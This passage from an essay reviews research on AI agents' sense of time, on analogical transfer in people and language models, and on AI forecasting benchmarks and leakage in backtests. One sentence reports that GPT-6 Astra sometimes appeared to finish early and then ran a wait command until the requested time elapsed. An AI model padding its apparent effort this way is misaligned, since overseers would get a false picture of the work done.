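The lack of a countdown doesn't fully explain why the agents missed deals. Repeated reminders to act with urgency, which didn't state the time left, produced more deals than the countdown did. In May 2026 the researchers told agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each move. The deal rate between copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest rose from 1.7% to 35.7%, while GPT-5-mini's fell from 16.3% to 14.3%. GPT-5.1-chat-latest could evidently estimate the time well enough to be useful but didn't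 do so unprompted. No people took part, so the study doesn't show how well human negotiators would do with one warning and no clock.

### How long its own work will take

In April 2026 Garikaparthi tested whether models can predict how long their own work will take. He asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, ranging from a one-line program to a regular-expression engine, and then timed them. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the true duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models tended to guess too low, and their guesses had no significant relation to the true durations.

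The models could easily tell which of two randomly chosen tasks would take longer. Garikaparthi then picked 11 pairs in which the task labelled as harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 got only two right. This shows that GPT-5 relied on apparent difficulty, but not that it is generally bad at ordering tasks by duration. The pairs were chosen so that difficulty would mislead anyone who used it as a guide, and some of the differences were tiny, such as 9.4 seconds against 10.1.

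Newer agents make smaller errors in estimating time on longer work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) tested three agents on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including coding, web research and office software. Each agent predicted how long a task would take it, and a separate run of the same task gave the true time. For 23 finished tasks, the agents also estimated afterwards how long they had worked. The paper expresses each error as a factor, so estimates of 5 minutes and 20 minutes for a 10-minute task are both off by a factor of 2.

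| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical error of forecast | Typical error afterwards, without time cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.6× | about 2.6× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.9× | about 2.6× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.8× | 5.4× |

Although the median forecasts were identical, the agents gave longer forecasts for longer tasks, roughly in proportion to the actual times. They also weren't just repeating how long people take. In an earlier trial, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as it would. For rebuilding one large program, it predicted 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person.

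Estimates made afterwards depended heavily on time cues in the transcript. Work sessions contain many incidental ones, such as file dates and messages reporting that a test finished in 2.34 seconds. With these cues, Sol's typical error was a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed them, it rose to 5.4. Much of that error came from short exam questions. On the other tasks, the three agents' typical errors without time cues were between 1.4 and 2.0.

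### People's sense of time

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, a bias psychologists call the planning fallacy. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 56. The AgentTime agents instead overestimated how long their work would take between 63% and 83% of the time, so neither group forecasts its own work well.

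Judging a short interval without a clock is a different skill. People's errors grow roughly in proportion to the interval, a regularity known as scalar timing. Someone who is typically off by 1 second when judging 10 seconds will be off by about 6 seconds when judging a minute. The psychologist John Gibbon built this regularity into a theory of animal timing in 1977, and later researchers applied the theory to people.

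AgentTime's measure would also suit people, because an error that grows in proportion to the interval is a constant factor. The person in the example misses by a factor of about 1.1 at both lengths. But Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did not test people, so the example is not a measured human score. A person without a watch still gets hungry and sees the light change, whereas an agent without timestamps has little evidence of elapsed time except the length and content of its transcript. Even without a direct comparison, Premise 2, that AI systems do these things worse than people, is most plausible for judging elapsed time without a clock or timestamps.

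### Whether a clock settles the matter

An AI agent may not need an internal clock if it can look up the time whenever it needs to, as people do with watches. The software that runs the agent can easily provide a clock, but the clock helps only if the agent checks it at the right moment and acts on the reading.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested whether agents check the clock. It simulated a week of everyday activities during which an agent had to carry out 81 deferred tasks, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00. The agent could see the clock, the inbox and other sources of information only by asking for them. The best of eight setups scored 65.1% on a measure that penalises both missed tasks and tasks done when they were not due. A setup with automatic reminders every 30 minutes scored only 57.8%, because its agents carried out many tasks at the wrong time. The newest OpenAI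 model tested was GPT-5.4. People forget deferred tasks too, and Liu and Gabriel cite research linking such lapses to airline accidents.

In November 2026, Su, Wang and colleagues found in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* that agents can read the clock correctly and still give outdated advice. In one of their scenarios, a user books a health check for 6 May and saves notes on how to prepare. On 5 June the user returns to the conversation and asks how to plan the evening. The agent should recognise that the appointment has passed and that nobody has recorded whether the user went. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote in its reasoning that 6 May had passed, but then told the user to copy out the appointment details and try again tomorrow.

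Of the five models in the study, the four that showed their reasoning called the clock tool in 105 of 112 turns when the event had passed and the prompt gave no date. Yet 42 of the 92 classifiable answers still treated the event as upcoming. The four models had answered at least 69 of 70 simple date questions correctly, so the errors did not come from arithmetic. In 342 of a larger set of 346 answers, which included some where the harness had supplied the time, the models wrote in their reasoning that the date had passed. In 116 of those 342, the final answer still had instructions to prepare for the event.

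The researchers then varied how the time reached all five models. The table compares matched answers to the same question.

| What the harness added | Outdated answers with only a clock tool available | Outdated answers with the addition |
|---|---|---|
| The current date, in the user's message | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| The result of a clock call, before the model began its answer | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
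| A note giving both dates and whether the event had passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

Su and colleagues conclude that working out the relation between the dates is the main bottleneck. The reasoning traces from their own study make this doubtful, since the models had nearly always worked it out already. The note may have helped because it put the conclusion next to the question, where the model would use it. The note did not fully solve the problem. In 54% of the answers that followed such a note, the wording suggested that the event had taken place, although some may only have raised the possibility.

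The mistake was also easy to make in this test because the saved notes included a plan to rest "tonight" and resume preparing the next day, which a model could apply to the wrong evening. All the conversations were synthetic and in Chinese, and another language model graded the answers. The failure rate also varied by model. When given the clock reading, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave outdated advice in 20 of 24 answers, and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 21.

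These results show why a test should grade what an agent does. In one case from *TIME* (2026), a user with a 5:00 pm deadline writes at 4:57, and the assistant passes if it shows any awareness of the deadline, even in reasoning the user may never see. By a similar standard, nearly all of the 346 answers would have passed, including the 116 that told people to prepare for an event that was already over. *ChronoState* (2026) explores a different remedy by feeding the elapsed time to a model through a hidden channel instead of the visible prompt.

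AgentTime offers the best evidence on how well leading agents use a clock. It asked agents to work on each task for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours, and let them all check the time. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the requested time for a given task was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer and Fable only 1.9 times. Asked to spend 75 seconds on one chemistry question, Fable reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock. It then counted the 75 seconds from that reading and answered after 15 minutes.

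The difference between Astra and Fable persisted when the researchers ran each model in the other's harness, so most of it comes from the models. Both models were built with present methods, so Astra's record counts against premise 4's claim that such methods cannot close the gap, at least for keeping to a schedule when a clock is available.

In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish its work early and then ran a command to wait until the time was up. It may have had little left to do, since asking Astra to work about 16 times longer raised its score on only 23% of tasks.

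## Applying past cases to changed conditions

Critics say that AI systems can't apply patterns from the past to new conditions. An agent that tells a user to prepare for last month's appointment shows a narrower form of this failure, because it is following a plan that no longer fits the circumstances. People often apply past patterns through analogical transfer, which means solving a new problem by using the structure of a known one.

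Analogical transfer means applying a past case to a different kind of problem. It differs from recall and interpolation. A doctor who recognises a disease she has treated before can recall the treatment and use it unchanged. If she knows the right doses for patients of 60 and 80 kilograms, she can interpolate a dose for a patient of 70. Surgeons used an analogy when they borrowed the checklist from airline pilots. Coping with distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained and those in which it is used, is a broader ability. A spam filter may keep working after spammers change their wording, even if it draws on no particular earlier case.

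### Structure mapping

In *Analogy* (2025), the psychologist Dedre Gentner divides analogical transfer into retrieval, mapping and evaluation. A person remembers an earlier case, works out which of its parts correspond to parts of the new one, and checks whether the conclusions fit the facts.

Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) holds that an analogy carries over relations between things and drops their surface features. For a Paris driver who hires a car in London, the rule "keep to the right" is a surface feature of the old case and would cause a crash. But in both cities the driver sits on the side nearest the oncoming cars, and this relation between driver, car and traffic carries over.

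A mapping also has to give each thing in the old case one counterpart in the new one. People prefer matching sets of causally connected relations to matching isolated ones, a preference Gentner calls systematicity. If part of such a set has no known counterpart in the new case, the analogy suggests that one exists. That suggestion can be wrong, so it then has to be evaluated.

### A bank run by phone

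Suppose a regulator in March 2023 wants to apply the lessons of Northern Rock to Silicon Valley Bank. Northern Rock was a British mortgage lender. When its customers learned in September 2007 that it needed emergency support from the Bank of England, they queued outside its branches until the government guaranteed their deposits four days later. Silicon Valley Bank's customers, many of them technology companies, withdrew their money online, taking out $42 billion on 9 March 2023. Regulators closed the bank the next day.

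Both bank runs had the same causes. A bank makes long-term loans with money that depositors can withdraw at any time, so it can't repay everyone at once. Depositors who expect others to withdraw therefore gain by withdrawing first, and each withdrawal gives the rest more reason to follow. Whether depositors use branches or phones affects how fast a run happens but not why it happens.

| Lesson of 2007 | What to do with it in 2023 | Reason |
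|---|---|---|
| Depositors run when insurance doesn't cover their money | Keep | Most of the bank's deposits were above the US insurance limit |
| A guarantee that people believe stops the run | Keep | Fear of loss still drives the withdrawals |
| Officials have several days to arrange a guarantee | Change to hours | Online transfers don't wait for a cashier |
| News of trouble spreads by television and by the sight of queues | Change to private messages | The customers and their investors knew one another |
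| The length of the queues shows how bad the run is | Discard | A bank can lose most of its deposits with nobody on the pavement |

A regulator who looked only at the surface might dismiss the comparison, because a mortgage lender in Newcastle has little in common with a bank for Californian start-ups. But applying the old case unchanged would mean planning for a run lasting several days rather than hours. After finding the old case and matching its parts to the new one, the regulator must still adjust the timescale. Novick and Holyoak (1991) call this step adaptation, and the critics' argument depends on it more than on any other step.

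### How often people notice an analogy

People are good at using an analogy that someone points out to them but poor at noticing one themselves. The best-known evidence comes from *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), in which Gick and Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their way, and weak rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

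Some students had first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would destroy any large force, so he divides his army into small groups that converge on the fortress by different roads. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the army to the rays and the roads to the paths through the body. The match is imperfect because the mines threaten the army, while the rays threaten the tissue around the tumour. The medical problem also doesn't mention many paths, so the students had to supply that fact.

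| What the students had read | Instruction | Found the converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| No story | None | 8% of 50 |
| A story with the same solution but a less similar problem | Use the story | 49% of 45 |
| The fortress story | Use the story | 76% of 47 |
| The fortress story and two irrelevant ones, all memorised | One of the stories may help | 92% of 12 |
| The same three stories | None | 20% of 15 |
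| The fortress story alone, memorised | None at first, then a hint | 43% of 37, rising to 76% |

The students who memorised three stories and received no hint remembered the fortress story as well as those who got a hint, so forgetting can't explain their low success rate. Two of the three who found the solution said they hadn't thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one student in 15 made the connection unprompted. These groups were small, but Pedone (2001) reports a similar pattern across Gick and Holyoak's 1980 and 1983 experiments. About 30% of people used a dissimilar story without a hint, and roughly another 50% did so after a hint.

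Students also transferred ideas that didn't work. In another experiment, they proposed their own plans for the general, and 24 suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road. Ten of those 24 then suggested spreading the ray treatment over time, which would harm the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. Three of the other 21 students suggested the same. Some of the students may have seen the flaw, since the instructions invited every idea, including ones they might later reject.

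Other psychologists objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is unlike ordinary life. Gentner describes a 2015 study by Trench and Minervino that met this objection by using popular films, such as *Jurassic Park*, that the participants had already seen. They had to argue for a course of action in a situation with the same structure as a scene from one of the films. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film in their argument, compared with 30% when only the structure matched. Experts in a field are better at retrieving cases that share only a structure.

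Premise 1 requires an AI system to adapt past patterns about as well as people can. That standard is lower than the argument suggests when the task is to notice a distant analogy without help.

### Leaders and the lessons of history

Political leaders constantly compare the present with the past, and often do it badly. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* examines the American decisions on Vietnam in 1965, when officials looked to Korea, the Munich agreement of 1938 and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. *Past Meets Present* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), citing Khong and others, reports that politicians tend to seize on the first analogy they think of, trust superficial similarities and rarely analyse the comparison in depth.

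Richard Neustadt and Ernest May's *Thinking in Time* (1986) discusses the swine flu scare of 1976, when a soldier in New Jersey died of a virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. The US government vaccinated about 40 million people, but no pandemic came. Neustadt and May advise officials to list the similarities and differences between past and present before relying on a comparison, roughly as the table of bank-run lessons does.

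These books can't show how often leaders go wrong, because scholars tend to study important episodes and disasters. A leader may also choose an analogy to win over an audience rather than to reach a decision. Volodymyr Zelensky tailored the historical parallels in his speeches to the country he was addressing. *Your Past is my Present* (Menon, Abramson and colleagues, 2025) found that excerpts from these speeches stirred emotions everywhere they were tested but increased support for aiding Ukraine only in Israel.

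### Altered-problem tests

Most tests of analogy in language models put the old case and the new one side by side in the prompt. They therefore measure mapping, which people do well after a hint, but not retrieval.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, the solver sees *a b c d* change to *a b c e* and must change *i j k l* in the same way. Most people answer *i j k m*. However, GPT-3 did worse than people on analogies between stories.

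In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West objected that the study's methods could not establish a general ability to reason about new problems, because the training text might have contained many similar puzzles. An altered-problem test addresses this objection by keeping a problem's structure and changing its familiar surface or one of its rules. For example, the prompt might give an alphabet in which *b* and *u* have swapped places. If the rule is "replace the last letter with the next one", *q r s t* should become *q r s b*, because *b* now follows *t*. A solver who understands the rule can apply it unchanged, while one who relies on the ordinary alphabet will answer *q r s u*.

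The altered problem may simply be harder, so people have to take both versions too. The quantity of interest is the model's extra loss:

*extra loss = (model's original score − model's altered score) − (people's original score − people's altered score)*

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran such tests on hundreds of people and three OpenAI models. Besides letter strings, they used grids of digits that follow a pattern, with one cell blank. The original grids always had the blank at the bottom right. In one altered version they moved the blank, and in another they replaced the digits with symbols.

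| Solver | Original grids | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

When the blank was in a different position, GPT-4's score fell by 33.3 points while people's rose by 5.6, a difference of 38.9 points. When symbols replaced the digits, the change in GPT-4's score was only 0.7 points worse than the change in people's, so GPT-4's performance did not depend on the digits themselves.

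On the simplest letter problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets and GPT-4 averaged 45%. People's scores stayed fairly steady as the alphabets became stranger, while the models' scores fell. On the hardest letter problems, both people and models did badly with every alphabet, and a score that is already as low as 20% can't fall much further.

Lewis and Mitchell also asked GPT-4 and people which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. GPT-4 chose correctly in all 18 cases when the right story came first but in only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% either way. Rewording the right story lowered GPT-4's score from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. With so few stories, the difference between these drops could be due to chance.

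### What the extra loss means

A large extra drop in performance shows that a model's success on the original problems depended on something that the alteration removed. This could be familiarity with the problems. Alternatively, the altered problems may require an additional skill that the model lacks for reasons unrelated to analogy.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) proposed that the additional skill was counting. They argued that to use a shuffled alphabet, a model has to convert each letter into its position in the list, and language models were known to count badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to find the positions, and its accuracy rose to about the human level.

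Lewis and Mitchell replied that the puzzle requires only knowing which letter comes next. GPT-4 answered that question perfectly when they asked it directly. They also pointed out that the code helped less with problems about sorting letters or repairing a sequence, where positions are less useful.

A further weakness of the experiment with code is that Webb and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4 to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from writing out the reasoning, which made a large difference on Allen's interval relations. Counting also can't explain the results for the digit grids, because moving the blank doesn't shuffle any list. A simpler explanation is that the model can continue the text when the blank is at the end, as it was trained to do, but has to supply something that belongs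 earlier when the blank is in the middle. GPT-4 located the moved blank in nine tries out of nine, so it could at least parse the layout.

Both sides therefore have a point. The 2024 results show that GPT-4's skill was fragile in a way that people's was not, but they don't establish how much of that fragility came from analogical reasoning itself. Neither side tested a model trained to reason at length.

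### Reasoning models

Later evidence on altered problems is scarcer and less direct. When Cohn and Blackwell replaced the names of Allen's relations with invented words, o1 lost little accuracy. This tested deduction rather than analogy, but it shows that a reasoning model can follow a familiar structure when the words are unfamiliar.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) presents the most informative recent test. In each task, the solver must infer a rule, such as "recolour whatever is inside the box", from three pairs of coloured grids, then apply it to ten new grids with different objects, colours and positions. A program generated the 1,600 tasks, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

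The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, produced 63% of the output grids correctly, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of tasks. If Qwen3.5-27B either found the full rule for a task or missed it entirely, it would get all ten grids right or none, and would complete about 63% of tasks. If its errors were random and equally likely on every grid, it would complete only about 1% (0.635^10 ≈ 0.011). The actual results fall between these two cases. The models often seem to find a rule that works for some grids and fails for others, though errors in applying a correct rule could produce the same pattern, because one wrong cell makes a grid incorrect.

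*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) warns that a model might reach the same answer as a person through a shortcut that happens to fit the examples. A person who works out that a puzzle removes the top and bottom objects can probably do the same with objects of any size or colour, but a model relying on a shortcut might not.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the numbers the models compute internally while reading a task. Tasks that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar internal patterns even when they had very different rules and scenes. The models therefore represent something more abstract than each puzzle's surface details. The models scored lowest on tasks about counting, ordering, and telling same from different, and Qwen3.5-27B got only 33% of the counting grids right.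 Webb and colleagues' suspicion about counting may still apply to some models.

The study covers only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and was not designed to compare them with people. It can't settle premise 2 for the strongest systems.

### Historical analogies from models

Models can easily produce historical parallels. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), GPT-5 retold historical events as fantasy and science fiction without naming the people or places involved. To write such a story, a model has to keep the relations between events while changing nearly everything else. GPT-5 also served as the judge, and it correctly picked the event behind each story from two candidates 99% of the time. Because the same model wrote and judged the stories, the judge may have picked up hints that a human reader would miss.

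A fluent analogy can also be useless. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a small model only on texts from 1800 to 1875. When they asked it about modern things, it described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". They value such answers as a guide to how Victorians saw the world, but this one would not help anyone learn to use a computer.

A harness can also supply the hint that Gick and Holyoak's students needed. *The Living Library* (2026) describes a system for the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library that answers visitors' questions about subjects such as electric cars. One model chooses a relevant story from a catalogue of 108 and writes a short note on why it applies. A second model receives both and answers in Roosevelt's voice. The designers prepared the catalogue in advance, so the first model searches far less material than a person's memory contains.

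Li and colleagues tested the retrieval of historical cases more directly by giving models a description of an event and asking for a comparable one from the past. Twenty of the events had well-known answers, such as the 1918 pandemic for COVID-19. Another 160 had no standard answer, and three annotators from a history department ranked the suggestions in a sample of the results. GPT-3.5 did well on the famous cases when asked directly and poorly on the others, which suggests that it had memorised many of the famous comparisons.

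Li and colleagues also built an automatic score that resembles structure mapping. GPT-4 summarises the topic, background, process and result of each event, and rates how similar the two events are on each at an abstract level, from 1 to 4. The score for each of the four is

*weight × abstract similarity × (0.35 − overlap in wording)*

and it can't fall below zero. Process and result have a weight of 2, background 1 and topic 0.5. Two events whose processes have an abstract similarity of 3 and a word overlap of 0.10 earn 2 × 3 × 0.25 = 1.5 points for process. If the overlap reaches 0.35, they earn nothing. The score agreed fairly well with human rankings, with a correlation of about 0.7, but the researchers had chosen the weights to maximise that agreement.

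The models tended to suggest events that involved the same countries or people instead of the same underlying process, a mistake historians also find in politicians. Asking a model to criticise and revise its suggestions reduced the problem, although the models accepted their first set of candidates about 90% of the time. The main experiments used GPT-3.5 and a Llama model with 8 billion weights, both far weaker than current systems. Li and colleagues judged only the choice of event. They did not assess the models' reasons or ask which lessons of the old event still held, so their study did not test adaptation.

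The wording of an event's description could change the analogy the model gave. Li and colleagues wrote two accounts of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The model gave the storming of the Bastille as the analogy when the account described citizens protesting against election fraud, and the Reichstag fire when it described a mob trying to overturn a legitimate election. But for Edward Snowden's leaks, it gave the Pentagon Papers whether the description called him a defender of privacy or a traitor.

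## Forecasting events after the training data ends

Forecasts can draw on historical analogies, and events eventually show whether a forecast was right. In most tests, a model may have seen the answers during training, but forecasting avoids this problem because the events happen after training. A model that gives odds in November 2026 on an election in 2027 can't have memorised the result, so it has to work from earlier elections, judge how far they still apply, and allow for what has changed since.

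Most forecasting systems can search the web, so they can find information about many events after their training cutoff, though not the outcome they are predicting. Forecasting tests therefore measure how well a system combines patterns from its training with recent facts in its context.

### The Brier score and base rates

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score:

*Brier score = (p − y)²*

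Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event's true probability is *q*, a forecast of *p* scores (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) on average. The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Even a perfect forecaster averages 0.16 on events with a true probability of 0.8.

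A base rate is the frequency with which something has happened in similar cases, and a forecast based on it can be more accurate than one based on a vivid story. Suppose ten unions threaten to strike, and in the past one such threat in ten led to a strike. One forecaster gives every union a 10% chance of striking. Another reads dramatic reports about three of the unions and gives those three a 70% chance and the other seven 5%. One of the three then strikes.

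| Forecaster | The union that strikes | Two with dramatic reports but no strike | Seven others | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the base rate | 0.81 | 0.01 each | 0.01 each | 0.090 |
| Follows the reports | 0.09 | 0.49 each | 0.0025 each | 0.109 |

The second forecaster picked out the right union but still did worse, because the two false alarms outweighed the other forecaster's single miss.

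Real questions often favour the base rate too. *FutureEval Spring Results*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that 67% of the yes-or-no questions in its spring 2026 contest resolved to no. Metaculus' prompt for its own bots included the line "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, names base rates as AI's main advantage. An AI agent can look up historical frequencies for almost every part of a forecast in half an hour, while a person would need a week. A forecaster can therefore score well partly by expecting little to change, so a good average score is only indirect evidence that the forecaster can adapt to change.

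### ForecastBench

The best-known comparison of people and AI systems at forecasting is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *ForecastBench* (2024) describes an initial set of 1,000 questions about events whose outcomes nobody yet knew, so no model could have memorised the answers. Experts, members of the public and language models all answered a sample of 200.

The questions are either dataset questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics, or market questions, which come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In prediction markets, people bet on events, and the price serves as an estimate of probability. The experts were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A 2015 study found that they could tell 300 days in advance which events would happen, as reliably as ordinary forecasters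 could 60 days in advance.

Superforecasters initially ranked first and the median public forecast second, ahead of every model. By October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the public had fallen to 22nd place. The best model, GPT-4.5, still trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 to their 0.081. The institute extended the trend and projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Its later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected November 2026.

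Parity with superforecasters seems to have come slightly early. On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches the web for current information and combines forecasts from several models. A test comparing it with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is almost no evidence of a difference but does not prove that they are equal. The institute also said that many of the margins of error overlapped substantially.

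Superforecasters and the best specialised AI were still very close in the standings around September 2026. The standings now use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for question difficulty. Always answering 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The columnist Tim Harford, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, gives 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI and 62.8 for the public. Language models without special tuning scored just over 61, so much of the specialised systems' advantage probably comes from their harnesses and extra training.

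The superforecasters' results in this comparison date from July 2024, when 39 of them answered once. They have answered no questions in common with the newest systems. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that they worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating usually make them more accurate. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

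### What the market price contributes

On market questions, people and models also received the market's price from ten days before the forecast was due, so they could see what others thought. One set of GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, which suggests that the model mostly repeated them.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, measured how much the prices helped. ForecastBench runs some of its own models both with and without them.

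| Forecaster on market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

The ordinary models did little better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the market price, and were less accurate than the price itself when they were. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the due date, and none was demonstrably more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

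The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so giving AI systems the prices doesn't make the comparison unfair. However, a high score on market questions doesn't measure independent judgement. Cassi's system scored almost six points more than the price in its prompt would have, but a system with web access may have found a newer price.

### Tournaments in 2026

Metaculus used new human forecasts and hid them from the bots. Between January and April 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. The bots could search the web. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other.

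For a yes-or-no question that ends in a yes, the head-to-head score is

*100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)*

If the professionals give an event an 80% chance, the bots give it 76%, and it happens, the bots score about −5. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, roughly equivalent to giving the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25, or about 1% less, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

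The individual results were less favourable to AI. Metaculus reported that nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, although luck affects individual rankings more than it affects team scores. The bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, but these differences are uncertain because there were so few questions of each kind.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that hundreds of entrants had answered questions such as how much Brent crude oil would cost. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions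 were about events only about four months ahead. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic thinks that people are still better at forecasting years ahead, but nobody has yet tested this rigorously.

### Leakage

Questions about the future can take months to settle, so developers often use a backtest, in which they pretend it is a past date and ask a system about events that have since happened. They can repeat the test as often as they like, because they can erase the system's memory each time. The danger is leakage, in which information from after the pretended date reaches the system through its training data, its search results or the question itself.

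*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) identifies several ways a system can answer questions in a backtest correctly without forecasting. Suppose a backtest in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a tester in 2025 could know the answer only if it was no. A system that knows the date of the test can therefore deduce that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset, and at least 10% in another, had a similar flaw.

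Search engines also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded pages from December 2018 onwards, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pages may have been old, but later events had probably influenced how the search engine ranked them. Training cutoffs are also unreliable, since developers may add newer material in later stages of training.

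Even a small leak can distort the score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a shift in the forecast towards the true answer. Suppose a model would forecast 0.6 without leakage and the event happens, for a Brier score of 0.16. If a faint memory of later news moves the forecast halfway to 1, it becomes 0.8 and the score falls by three quarters, to 0.04. In general, moving the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the true answer leaves (1 − *w*)² of the original score.

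The standard check for leakage, where a model has already seen the answers in training, compares the model's accuracy on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried it on five leading models, using only events after each model's cutoff, which the models could not have memorised. Four of the five still showed the same pattern as leakage, because their knowledge was fresher for the earlier questions and they answered those more accurately.

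Zhang and Stadie prove that a model's forecasts and the outcomes alone can't distinguish legitimate knowledge from memorised outcomes. One remedy is to look for a sudden jump in errors at the training cutoff. This suggests leakage, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes stop there. Another remedy is to compare the model with one that can't have seen the outcomes. With such methods, Zhang and Stadie found one sign of leakage at a cutoff, but no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious on the standard check.

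These problems are a reason to discount early claims that AI systems had matched superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111, but it was tested on two rounds of ForecastBench whose answers were already available. The live results from 2026 don't have this weakness.

### Models trained only on old text

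Telling a modern model to ignore what it learned after some date doesn't work reliably. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes this to models' inability to judge which of their knowledge is too recent. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that the problem is worst when the later knowledge is only causally related to the question. The alternative is to train a model from scratch on text from before the date. Researchers call this a vintage or time-locked model.

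*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several language models with fixed training cutoffs. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, which lets economists test financial forecasts without hindsight. The Ranke-4B models have cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduced TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and comes with a test of 2,344 events. The test measures the model's knowledge and checks whether it includes anything from after 1913.

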